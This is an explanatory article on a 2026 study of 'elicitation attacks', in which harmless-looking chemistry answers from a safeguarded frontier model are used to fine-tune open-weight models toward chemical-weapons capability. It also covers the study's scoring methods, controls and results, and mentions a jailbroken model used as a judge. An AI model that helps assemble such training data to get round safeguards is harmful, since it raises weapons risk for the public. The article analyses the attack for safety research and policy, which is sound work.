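# Anthropic's January 2026 study of harmless fine-tuning data and chemical weapons capability

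## What the study reported, and the terms needed to read it

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and four colleagues, January 2026) reported that an AI model anyone can download becomes better at chemical weapons tasks after further training on harmless-looking chemistry answers. Those answers came from a more capable commercial model, which its developer had protected against misuse. The researchers asked it for nothing dangerous, so its protections did not block their questions. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the downloadable model's earlier scores and those of an unrestricted commercial model. The researchers named this technique an elicitation attack.

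The lead author, Jackson Kaunismaa, was a fellow of MATS, an independent programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The conference slides list four other authors (Avery Griffin, John Hughes, Mrinank Sharma and Erik Jones) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The sixth author, Christina Knight, worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. The group released the paper on 20 January 2026, and Anthropic announced it on 26 January. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for machine learning research, published it later that year. The abstract on the conference's site is identical to the one released in January.

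### The two kinds of model, and what passes between them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The frontier models discussed here run only on computers their developer controls, so the developer can screen users' requests and the model's answers, or close a user's account. Models soon lose frontier status. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the frontier model used for the study's main results, came out in 2024 and is now several generations old.

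The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. Once they are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private and change it. Kaunismaa and colleagues call such models "open-source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes the two terms. It defines an open-source model as one that also comes with components such as its source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, though experts still disagree about exactly which components the label requires. The distinction does not affect the attack because the attack needs only the weights.

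Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's existing weights and usually takes far less computing power than the initial training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. Companies and hobbyists fine-tune open-weight models every day to make them better at, for example, legal drafting or a language that the original developer neglected.

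Training a model on examples from another model, usually a stronger one, is called distillation. Developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Outsiders also distil models without permission, sometimes on an industrial scale, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives examples. Someone who distils a frontier model to build a cheap French tutor wants to copy its ability to teach French. An elicitation attack is an unusual use of distillation because the attacker wants an ability that the examples don't teach directly. In this study, the attacker collects examples in one subject because training on them also improves the attacker's own model in a neighbouring subject, which the frontier model would refuse to teach.

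An output safeguard assesses each request or answer separately. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and some add a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The attack depends on this separate assessment, because the harm that Kaunismaa and colleagues describe does not come from any single answer.

### The threat the authors describe

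According to Kaunismaa and colleagues, a person who wants an AI model's help with a chemical weapon must choose between models that will answer badly and models that could answer well but refuse. The following table is adapted from a grid in their slides that compares models by willingness and capability. "Willingness" here means only that a model does not refuse.

| Model | Willingness to answer | Scientific capability |
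|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | High, once somebody has altered it | Weak |
| Frontier model with safeguards | Refuses unless jailbroken | Strong |
| Open-weight model after distillation | High | Strong |

Open-weight models show high willingness, even though their developers often train them to refuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the effects of that training. Bengio and colleagues note that bad actors can do this to a downloaded model, and that the developer cannot take back a release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues for international work on open-weight misuse because the safeguards are relatively easy to remove and the risks cross borders irreversibly once the weights are released.

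Kaunismaa and colleagues write that open-weight models typically lack the scientific knowledge to produce a coherent chemical weapons procedure. This claim applies to the models they tested, which date from 2024. Both open-weight and frontier models have improved a good deal since then, so researchers have to measure the gap between them again with each generation.

The attack tries to combine the two properties in three stages. The attacker first writes questions in a field close to the harmful one without asking for anything dangerous, then gets answers from a safeguarded frontier model, and finally fine-tunes an open-weight model on the questions and answers.

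"Strong" in the bottom row of the table describes the attacker's goal better than the result. A model that has closed about 40% of a gap still has most of it left to close, and Kaunismaa and colleagues say that their attack does not currently match the capability of frontier models. They worry about what happens as frontier models improve. If a frontier model far exceeds some dangerous level of capability, they argue, an open-weight model trained on its harmless answers could also cross that level, even while remaining well behind the frontier model.

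If the open-weight model starts at a score *w*, the frontier model scores *s*, and fine-tuning closes a share *p* of the difference, the fine-tuned model scores *w* + *p*(*s* − *w*). It reaches a danger level *t* when *s* − *w* is at least (*t* − *w*)/*p*. When *p* is 0.4, the frontier model has to be at least 2.5 times as far above the starting score as the danger level is. For example, if the open-weight model starts at 20 and the danger level is 40, a frontier model that scores 70 is enough.

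So a developer cannot dismiss the attack merely because its partial gain falls short of the frontier. But this argument assumes that the share stays roughly constant as frontier models get further ahead, and that danger begins at some score. The study graded written answers to questions, and nobody has established which grade, if any, corresponds to a person being able to make a weapon.

The same arithmetic reveals an error in at least one summary of the study. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest on the forum LessWrong, makes the headline claim that the method recovers up to 71% of harmful capability gaps. The number is in the paper, but it involves two frontier models. The training answers came from Claude 4 Opus, while the gap was measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure therefore measures how close the fine-tuned model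 came to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not how much of the gap to its teacher, Claude 4 Opus, it closed. Suppose the open-weight model scores 0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 100 and Claude 4 Opus scores 150. A fine-tuned model that scores 71 has closed 71% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 47% of the gap to Claude 4 Opus. The 150 is invented, but if Claude 4 Opus is better at these tasks at all, the share of the gap to it that was closed is below 71%. The digest mentions Claude 4 Opus only further down, together with the lower figure for the case in which the teacher was also the model used for comparison.

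### How this differs from a jailbreak

Most public discussion of AI misuse concerns jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, as Bengio and colleagues define it, someone words a request to get past a model's safeguards and draw out harmful material, such as instructions for making a weapon. If it succeeds, the model gives an answer that its developer meant the safeguards to block. A reviewer who reads the exchange afterwards can see that something went wrong, and the developer can then try to fix the weakness.

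In an elicitation attack, every answer the frontier model gives may be one its developer meant to allow, and a reviewer who read the answers one by one would probably agree with each decision. The risk comes from somebody later using the whole collection to fine-tune a different model, on a computer the frontier developer cannot see. Kaunismaa and colleagues note that the developer sees only prompts and outputs that look benign. They call this a problem of ecosystem-level risk, which arises from several models used together and which a developer misses by judging each model alone.

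A frontier developer could therefore make its model very hard to jailbreak and still not prevent an elicitation attack. Jailbreak defences are still useful because they deal with people who ask for the dangerous answer outright, which is simpler to try. But a test that counts only forbidden answers will not count an elicitation attack as a failure.

A year before the 2026 study, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt argued in *Adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models* that individually safe models can be unsafe in combination. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe the attacks in that paper as prompt-based, and say those attacks also drew on a strong model's knowledge and a weak model's readiness to answer. With fine-tuning, the gain stays in the weak model's weights. The attacker no longer needs the frontier model after training, and closing the attacker's account then does not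 remove the gain.

The study tested only hazardous chemical synthesis and processing, so it is unknown how far the threat extends beyond chemistry. In their slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues raise biology as an open question because it may depend more on knowledge and so may behave differently.

### The decision to publish

Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that releasing the work poses risks, since a paper that describes a way round safeguards may help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. They defend the release on several grounds. Researchers have published attacks on AI models before, including some that gave adversaries a short-term advantage. Keeping quiet would be "security through obscurity", a computer security term for relying on an attacker's ignorance of a flaw, and attackers can find flaws for themselves. Defenders also need to know about the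 problem to work on it. As precautions, the group told model developers about the results before making them public and withheld the exact tasks, the grading rubrics and the examples for several of their prompts.

The comparison with computer security is only partly reassuring. When a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser and reports it privately, the vendor writes a patch, users install it, and publication some weeks later does limited damage. Advance warning helps much less here because no patch exists. The authors say that their attack calls for new, distributed safeguards, which pose research challenges. Nobody can patch the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, either. An attacker who reads the paper can act on it immediately, while defenders may need years to respond.

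Bengio and colleagues raise this objection more generally. They warn that work on defences against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offence, and that well-intentioned research can make risks worse. Their main example is software that finds security flaws, which attackers can use as well as defenders. They are writing about research on society's resilience to AI in general and do not assess this study, but their concern applies to it too.

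The researchers withheld only some details of the study. They kept back the tasks and rubrics, an obvious choice because a rubric for a weapons question shows what a good answer would contain. But they documented much of the experimental set-up so that others could replicate the work. Details that help an honest researcher check the result may also help someone repeat it for another reason, but leaving them out makes outsiders more dependent on the researchers' word. Without the rubrics in particular, nobody outside the group can fully check how it graded the answers.

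The case for publishing the general finding still seems strong. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, was common knowledge well before 2026, so a determined attacker did not need this paper to think of it. Private warnings could not have reached everyone who needed to hear about the danger, including the developers of open-weight models in several countries and the officials deciding what to require of them. It is harder to say whether the paper needed as much experimental detail as it has. A government would have learned nearly as much from a version that gave the results without the working, though the results would have been harder to replicate.

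Anthropic benefits commercially from a finding that distillation and open weights together create a weapons risk. It sells access to closed models, competes with developers who give their weights away, and has publicly accused other companies of distilling Claude without permission. But the study also reflects badly on Anthropic, because the answers in the main experiment came from its own model and the authors conclude that safeguards of the kind it relies on are not sufficient. That makes a self-serving result less likely, though the finding still needs replication by a group with no stake in the answer.

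## How answers about dangerous chemistry were scored

The finding that fine-tuning closed about 40% of a gap depends on the scores at each end of that gap, and answers to chemical weapons questions are unusually hard to score. One wrong solvent or temperature in a chain of steps can ruin the product, so several fluent pages may be worthless while a short, clumsy answer would work. Researchers could test most other chemical procedures in a laboratory, but nobody can responsibly carry out these, so only the text can be judged. The scores therefore don't measure whether a better text makes success in a laboratory more likely.

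Few people have the expertise to judge the answers, and their time is expensive, so Kaunismaa and colleagues relied on automatic measures and had specialists check them on a sample. The answers came from eight tasks, all taken from an earlier study of classifiers led by Mrinank Sharma, who is also a co-author of this one.

### Keyword counts and comparisons by part

The rubric score also comes from that earlier study. To build the rubric for a task, its researchers generated many good answers with an unrestricted version of Claude 3.6 Sonnet and picked out technical keywords that appeared often, such as temperatures, pressures and reagents. The score is the number of those keywords that a new answer contains.

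Counting keywords takes little effort and gives specific answers higher scores than vague ones. But it only checks whether a term appears, so an answer can score well even if its steps are in a physically implausible order. Kaunismaa and colleagues found basic errors of this kind in high-scoring answers. The count also gives every keyword the same weight, even though a temperature a few degrees off may only make a synthesis slightly less effective, while the wrong solvent can destroy the product.

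Their replacement, the anchored comparison, uses a language model to judge other models' answers. The researchers generated reference answers ("anchors") with frontier models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A language model then read several references and listed three or four subgoals they all shared. For each subgoal, the judge, a jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the tested answer and a reference on the accuracy of technical parameters, the level of detail and the coherence of the steps. The researchers subtracted the reference's score from the tested answer's score and averaged the differences over all subgoals and references. The result runs from 0 to 8, where 4 means the tested answer is equal to the references.

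Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that the references need not be correct, because they serve only as a consistent standard for comparison. That is reasonable for ranking two answers scored against the same references. But an answer that scores 4 may still be wrong, since it could match a flawed reference by sharing its flaws.

An invented example from baking shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a strong model's bread recipes yield ten keywords, among them "yeast", "knead" and an oven temperature. Recipe A is a few plain lines that contain five of the keywords and would produce a decent loaf. Recipe B is two polished pages with nine of the keywords, but in one step the baker stirs the yeast into boiling water. That kills the yeast, so the loaf doesn't rise. The rubric gives A 50% and B 90%.

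Suppose the subgoals in the anchored comparison are preparing the yeast, making the dough and baking. Recipe A matches the reference on all three and scores 4. If the judge detects the boiling water, it might rate B four points below the reference on yeast and, because B is more detailed, one point above it on the other two. The average difference is about −0.7, so B scores 3.3 and A wins. If the judge misses the boiling water and rates B equal to the reference on yeast, B scores 4.7 and wins.

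The example also shows a weakness in averaging the subgoal scores. Even when the judge catches the fatal error, the useless recipe scores less than a point below the good one, because each subgoal is scored separately even though a baker needs all of them to go right. A careful judge could also mark down the later stages, since dough with dead yeast won't rise, but the scoring method doesn't require this.

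### Agreement with experts

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested both measures in three ways. The first was a small study in which chemical weapons experts from Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, read 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. The answers came from Llama 3.3 70B (the paper's main open-weight model), a fine-tuned version of it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts rated on an 8-point scale which answer in each pair was more likely to let an adversary accomplish the task.

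The anchored comparison picked the same answer as the experts 88% of the time, and the rubric, which counted keywords, did so 75% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the experts 72% of the time. The rubric's lead over that rule is about four pairs in 120, so in this sample it was hardly better than choosing by length.

If the 120 pairs were independent, sampling error would put the anchored comparison's true agreement between 81% and 93%, and the rubric's between 67% and 82%. The anchored comparison is probably better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The pairs came from only four tasks, so they are not fully independent, and the real ranges are wider. The experts did not assess the other four tasks.

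The paper's main text doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to say how good 88% is. In other fields, experts often disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests models on professional reasoning, agreement between two experts applying the same criteria was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The better judge models' agreement with those experts was about 0.60. If chemical weapons experts would agree with each other on nine pairs in ten, 88% is close to the best any measure could achieve.

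Small expert studies are common in this kind of research, and chance can greatly affect their results. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that when a judge model and experts compared research reports, the model matched individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other 58% of the time. With only ten pairs of reports, the interval around the 68% was 54% to 80%.

The main text gives one agreement figure, 88%, for all the pairs together, but some pairs are easier to judge than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the original Llama is an easy comparison. Llama before and after fine-tuning is harder to judge because the answers are closer in quality, and this comparison bears most directly on the attack. The judge's agreement may therefore have been higher than 88% on the easy pairs and lower on the before-and-after pairs, which matter most.

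Evidence from law supports the general move from rubrics to comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, which practising lawyers then graded both ways. Rankings from pairwise comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for rubric scores. Judge models showed the same pattern. Legal experts had written the rubrics, so the weakness is not limited to keyword lists. The gap was much narrower for single judgements, with comparisons favouring the intended winner 66.9% of the time and rubrics 54.2%. Much of the advantage appeared only after Yang and colleagues combined many judgements.

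Nagl nevertheless recommends rubrics as the default for legal exams, because a reader can check and dispute each criterion. The anchored comparison keeps some of that benefit, since the judge works through named subgoals and leaves a transcript. After giving their own preferences, the Surge AI experts rated these transcripts for usefulness and accuracy, and 72% received at least 4 out of 5. That is encouraging, though a well-written explanation can persuade a reader even when it is wrong.

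### Mistakes planted on purpose

In the second test, Kaunismaa and colleagues checked whether the measures respond to errors. They took good answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had another model, GPT-4.1, insert realistic mistakes, such as a changed temperature, a different solvent or rearranged steps. The anchored comparison identified 50.9% of the mistakes in a way that lowered the final score, compared with 10.5% for the rubric.

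The better measure was nearly five times as sensitive, but it still missed about half the mistakes. Because one mistake can make a procedure useless, a high score is weak evidence that an answer would work. The judge is more dependable when an answer contains several mistakes. If it has an independent 50.9% chance of catching each serious mistake, it will catch at least one of three nearly nine times in ten, but will miss a single fatal flaw in an otherwise excellent answer about half the time.

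In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues at Oxford found the same insensitivity in medical rubrics. They inserted single errors of 13 kinds into answers to medical questions and scored each altered answer alongside its original. On all three benchmarks, the two versions most often received the same score. On the most sensitive benchmark, the original outscored the altered version 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least often, though clinicians agreed that such errors could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

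Farrow and colleagues attribute the problem to incomplete coverage. A rubric catches an error only if one of its criteria mentions the fact that the error changes, and nobody can list every possible error in advance. Keyword counts have the same limitation, since swapping one temperature for another lowers the count only if the original temperature was on the list. Longer lists would help only with errors that somebody has foreseen. The anchored comparison is better at catching unforeseen errors because the judge can draw on its own knowledge of chemistry.

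A judge with that freedom can also flag correct claims as errors. Farrow and colleagues checked each claim in an answer against search results, using pairs of answers that the rubrics had scored equally. This caught about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those originals may have contained real errors, but the researchers did not check.

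*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) counts false alarms against a judge. Ghafouri planted 416 errors in records of AI agents carrying out hospital tasks, then had six judge models assess each faulty record and its correct original separately. The score was the share of faulty records flagged minus the share of originals flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would catch every error but score zero. When the judges saw only an agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell them from records whose errors left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full record, the score rose to 0.75.

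Kaunismaa and colleagues counted a mistake as detected only if the judge identified it and the score fell, which is stricter than counting every drop in score. Requiring the score to fall was sensible, because a judge can notice a problem and still approve the answer. In 40 cases where judges had passed a faulty record, Ghafouri found nine explanations that acknowledged the contradiction and called the record safe anyway. But readers would also need to know how often the judge reports a mistake in an answer that is unaltered or has only a harmless change of wording, and the main text doesn't give that false-alarm rate.

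Kaunismaa and colleagues' examples of planted mistakes are all alterations, and judges may do worse with omissions, which can leave a text reading smoothly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight judge designs on clinical notes that a model had drafted from consultations. When a note contained something added or altered, the judges scored it below the clean version at rates between 0.79 and 0.94. When something was missing, the rates fell to between 0.50 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance.

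Listing the facts that the consultation had established and checking the note for each one helped. This is closer to a rubric than to an overall comparison, so the keyword count may be useful, because it at least drops when a listed item disappears. Listing subgoals should help a judge notice a missing stage, but the judge could still miss a small omission within a stage.

### Procedures that chemists had already vetted

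The third test used harmless chemistry, where good answers already exist. The researchers took articles from a journal that publishes detailed, expert-vetted procedures for making ordinary organic compounds. A frontier model wrote a task, reference answers and a rubric for each article. The researchers then scored the article and answers from the two main models.

| Source of the answer | Anchored comparison (0 to 8) | Share of rubric keywords |
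|---|---|---|
| Vetted journal article | 4.6 | About 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8 | About 40% |

On the keyword rubric, expert-vetted procedures scored no better than answers from a weak model and far worse than Claude's. This is probably because the keywords came from model-written answers, so the score partly measures how closely a text resembles the way models write. The open-weight model trains on Claude's answers, so it may well pick up Claude's vocabulary, which would raise its rubric score even if its chemistry had not improved. Where the two measures give different sizes for a gain, the anchored comparison deserves more weight.

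The scoring method ranked the three sources in the expected order, but the test made this somewhat easier because the frontier model wrote each task so that an ideal answer would reproduce the article. The articles also scored only 0.6 above parity with references that a model had written and nobody had vetted. Either those references were very good, or the top of the scale does not distinguish correct procedures from merely convincing ones very well.

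Judge models can favour text written by models. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, gave six judge models pairs of hospital discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model, in both orders. Swapping the order changed between 17% and 34% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, and the changes favoured the model's summary more often than the person's. A similar bias in the chemistry judge would have counted against the journal articles, so it is reassuring that they came out on top.

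However, a judge that grades human writing well may still grade model writing poorly. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert grader on solutions written by people, but failed the same test on solutions written by models. Every answer to the weapons tasks in Anthropic's study came from a model, so the journal test checked the study's judge on somewhat different material from the answers behind the main results.

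### How far to trust the judge

Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can hallucinate, making confident but false claims that can skew the scores. To reduce this, they run the judge several times and average over several references. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct errors the judge makes every time, such as getting the same reaction wrong.

Adding different judges may not help much either. Ghafouri found that combining six models raised the difference between faulty and correct records only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares AI systems that write literature reviews, reports that two judge models from different developers agreed with each other even on qualities where both disagreed with the experts, and suggests that both may favor polished prose. But judges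 don't always make the same errors. In *LeMat-Synth* (2025), experts and four judge models scored synthesis procedures that software had extracted from materials science papers, and the judges differed more from one another than from the experts. Regrading the weapons answers with a judge from another developer would therefore be a worthwhile check, and an easy one for anybody who has the answers.

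Results for model judges in other studies vary too widely for any of them to apply directly to weapons chemistry. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge matched physicians 93.1% of the time when it sorted answers to surgical patients' questions into four defined categories. But when Pakull and colleagues replaced their expert panel with judge models, 41.7% of the winners in pairwise comparisons changed. Some results are weaker because the models are older. In *ReFACT* (2025), GPT-4o could tell a correct scientific answer from a subtly false one only 60% of the time, but that model dates from 2024 and judges have improved since.

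The most relevant comparison is with harmless chemistry, which researchers could carry out. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) attempted 240 syntheses of eight solid oxides and measured the purity of each product. They then showed GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer model than the judge in the weapons study, two recipes for the same material and asked which would give the purer product. It was right 72% of the time. Its accuracy was 78% on materials with published recipes and 62% on materials that nobody had reported making, but with so few materials, that difference could be chance. When the two products were almost equally pure, its accuracy fell towards 50%.

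van Tilborg and colleagues also hid parts of the recipes to find out what the judge relied on. Without any information about the chemicals involved, its accuracy dropped only to 68%. Without the temperatures it dropped by about 14 points. The judge was working mostly from a rule of thumb that hotter is better, which happened to suit most of these materials. The test is narrower than the weapons tasks in one respect, because the recipes for a given material differed in their furnace conditions and little else, so the judge had no wrong ingredient to spot. Still, it shows that a strong model can grade chemistry well above chance without making much use of the chemistry.

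For the weapons study, whether the judge's errors favor one model matters more than how many errors it makes. If it overlooks mistakes equally often in every model's answers, the comparison between models may still be mostly valid. But fine-tuning might teach an open-weight model to write fuller, more specific answers whose remaining mistakes are harder to see, and its score would then rise faster than the usefulness of its answers. Length could contribute to this, since the judge treats longer answers as more detailed, and Kaunismaa and colleagues controlled for length in all but one of their experiments. Their expert study offers some further protection because it included answers from the fine-tuned model, although the experts, like the judge, could only read the answers. In a stronger check, experts would compare Llama's answers on all eight tasks from before and after fine-tuning, without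 knowing which were which, and the results would include how often the experts agreed with each other.

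## How much capability the open-weight models gained

Kaunismaa and colleagues reported their results as the "performance gap recovered", the share of the score difference between a weak model and a strong one that disappears after the weak model is fine-tuned. They used this measure because readers can't tell from a judge's scores alone, such as 1.8 for one model and 3.0 for another, whether the difference is large.

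### The formula and what it leaves out

Let *w* be the open-weight model's score before fine-tuning, *f* its score afterwards and *s* the strong model's score. The share recovered is

*p* = (*f* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

Suppose the open-weight model scores 1.0 before fine-tuning and 1.8 after, and the strong model scores 3.0. The open-weight model has gained 0.8 out of a possible 2.0, so it has recovered 40% of the gap. The table shows this and other invented examples.

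| Before (*w*) | After (*f*) | Strong model (*s*) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 40% |
| 5.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | −10% |
| 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 120% |
| 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 150% |

The share is negative when fine-tuning makes a model worse, which can happen if the examples are poor. It exceeds 100% when the fine-tuned model outperforms the strong one. It can also be very large because the two models were close before fine-tuning. In the last row the model gained only 0.3, less than half the gain in the first row.

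The percentage also doesn't measure how good the answers are. Two of the invented models recovered 40%, but on the study's scale, where 4 means equal to the reference answers, one ends far below the references and the other well above them.

On the harmless journal procedures described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.8, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6, and the articles scored 4.6. Closing 40% of the gap between the two models would raise Llama's score to about 1.5, still far below the articles' score. This calculation does not apply to the weapons tasks, which had different reference answers, and the paper's main text gives the weapons results only as percentages.

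The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of whether a weak model can usefully teach a stronger one. In that study, the weak model supplied the training labels, and the top of the range was the strong model's score when it was trained on correct labels instead. That score is a natural ceiling because it estimates the best the student could do. Kaunismaa and colleagues reversed the roles, making the strong model the teacher. The top of their range is a different model's score, which is only a convenient marker, and a student could score higher.

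The formula gives misleading results if the weak model starts out ahead of the strong one. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the measure invalid in that case. For example, if the open-weight model falls from 3.0 to 2.0 and the strong model scores 2.5, the formula divides −1.0 by −0.5 and returns 200%, which looks like a large gain even though the open-weight model got worse.

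To get the published figures, Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated the share of the gap closed on each task and then averaged the shares. This gives a lot of influence to tasks where the two models were already close. Suppose the strong model scores 3.0 on two tasks, and the weaker model improves from 1.0 to 1.4 on the first and from 2.5 to 3.0 on the second. The shares are 20% and 100%, which average 60%, but the model gained only 0.9 points out of a combined gap of 2.5, or 36%. Averaging the shares is defensible because it treats every task equally, but it means that "40% of the gap" is not quite the same as 40% of the points.

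### Results for four open-weight models

The researchers tried the attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Gemma 2 27B from Google and Qwen 2.5 72B from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. They fine-tuned all four on harmless chemistry answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the upper reference point for performance.

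All four open-weight models improved on the eight weapons tasks. The average share recovered ranged from 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B under the anchored comparison, in which a judge model compares answers part by part with references. The rubric, which counts keywords, showed larger gains, with Llama 3.3 70B at 61.5% and Gemma 2 27B at 34.2%.

Larger models may learn more from the attack, but the percentages don't establish this, because each is a share of that model's own gap to Claude. A small model usually starts lower and so has a larger gap. For example, if Claude scores 3.0, the small Llama starts at 0.4 and the large one starts at 1.2, then 24.7% of the small model's gap is 0.64 points and 38.8% of the large model's gap is 0.70 points, which is nearly the same gain. The large model would still end up much better, at 1.9 against about 1.0, and an attacker would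 care more about that than about the size of the improvement.

News reports and summaries of the study quote different numbers. Those in the next table are all for Llama 3.3 70B and measure its gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Figure | Where the training answers came from | How the answers were scored |
|---|---|---|
| 38.8%, often rounded to 39% or 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anchored comparison |
| 61.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Keyword rubric |
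| 33.7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a different set of harmless chemistry questions | Anchored comparison |
| 71.1% | Claude 4 Opus | Anchored comparison |

The 38.8% figure is the best single measure of how much of its teacher's lead the student closed, because the teacher was also the comparison model. The 61.5% figure comes from the same experiment, but the rubric may reward Claude's vocabulary. The 71.1% figure measures progress towards a model older than the teacher.

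Changing the harmless questions while keeping everything else similar gave 33.7%, a difference of about five points. The main finding is therefore more fairly described as "between a third and two fifths" than as a precise percentage.

### What the controls rule out

Kaunismaa and colleagues ran two controls to test how much the gains from training on Claude's chemistry answers depended on Claude. Practice at answering any chemistry questions might also have raised the model's score, or the model might have learned as much from published texts. Each control used roughly as much training text as the attack.

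In one control, the open-weight model trained on questions and answers it had written itself. The format and subject stayed the same, and only the source of the chemistry changed. If practice alone explained the gain, this control should have produced most of it.

In the other, the model trained on open chemistry textbooks from high school to undergraduate level. This tests whether the frontier model added anything to what is already public. The result matters for policy because if textbooks worked as well as Claude's answers, an attacker would not need a frontier model, and nothing its developer did about harmless questions would make a difference.

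Both controls made the models worse or helped them relatively little. According to the study's conference slides, only training on frontier answers gave consistent gains for all four models on both measures. This comparison is the most convincing part of the evidence, because most of the scoring weaknesses already described also apply to the controls, which did not produce the same rise.

The own-answers control is the cleaner of the two. It rules out that the training improves a model regardless of what the answers contain. It doesn't separate the effect of Claude's knowledge from the effect of its writing style, since Claude's answers differ from the model's own in both, but later experiments in the paper address that question.

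The textbook control is harder to interpret. Textbooks are continuous prose, while the attack uses questions and answers. A model trained to continue a textbook may get worse at responding to requests even as it learns some chemistry, which would make textbooks look less useful than they are. The researchers briefly tried the right remedy, turning textbook material into questions and answers, but the main text does not give the result. Introductory textbooks are also just one kind of public information. The control therefore supports the claim that Claude's answers were better training material than these textbooks in this form, but it would take more evidence to show that they were better than everything already public.

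Answer length could also have explained the gains. Models trained on long, thorough answers tend to write long answers, and both scoring methods favour length, since a longer answer seems more detailed to the judge and has more chances to include a keyword. A model that had only learned to write longer answers would then seem to know more chemistry. To prevent this, the researchers instructed every model to write answers of about the same length and discarded those that were much too long or too short. One experiment, which the main text doesn't identify, lacked this control.

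This precaution of holding length roughly constant could also hide some real improvement. Writers sometimes give longer answers because they know more, and in the expert study the longer answer was the better one 72% of the time. The reported gains are therefore probably too low in this respect, which is better than being too high because the claim is that the models improved.

### Stronger teachers, larger gains

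The researchers then varied the teacher model while keeping Llama 3.3 70B as the student. They collected answers about the same harmless chemistry from successive frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, trained a fresh copy of Llama on each model's answers, and scored the results. For both companies, each newer model gave a larger gain than the one before. More training data also helped, though much more on some tasks than on others.

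Llama recovered 71.1% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when trained on answers from Claude 4 Opus, released in May 2025, compared with 38.8% when trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. The two percentages are directly comparable because the student and the comparison model are the same, so the newer model's answers produced a gain about 1.8 times as large. Answers from Claude 3.6 Sonnet, released between the two, gave 47.2% in a separate experiment, which fits the trend if the comparison model was again Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

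This finding worries the researchers more than the size of any single gain. They summarize it in their slides as "No adversary innovation needed". An attacker who learned nothing new between 2024 and 2025 would still have got a better result in 2025, because the teacher model had improved.

One task raises the 71.1% average considerably. On that task, the fine-tuned Llama far outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovering about 180% of the gap. The average covers eight tasks, so the other seven must average about 56%. That is still clearly above 38.8%, so the trend doesn't depend on the outlier. But the claim that Llama nearly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the average better than it fits a typical task. The 180% may reflect a large improvement or just a small initial gap between the two models, and telling which would require the underlying scores.

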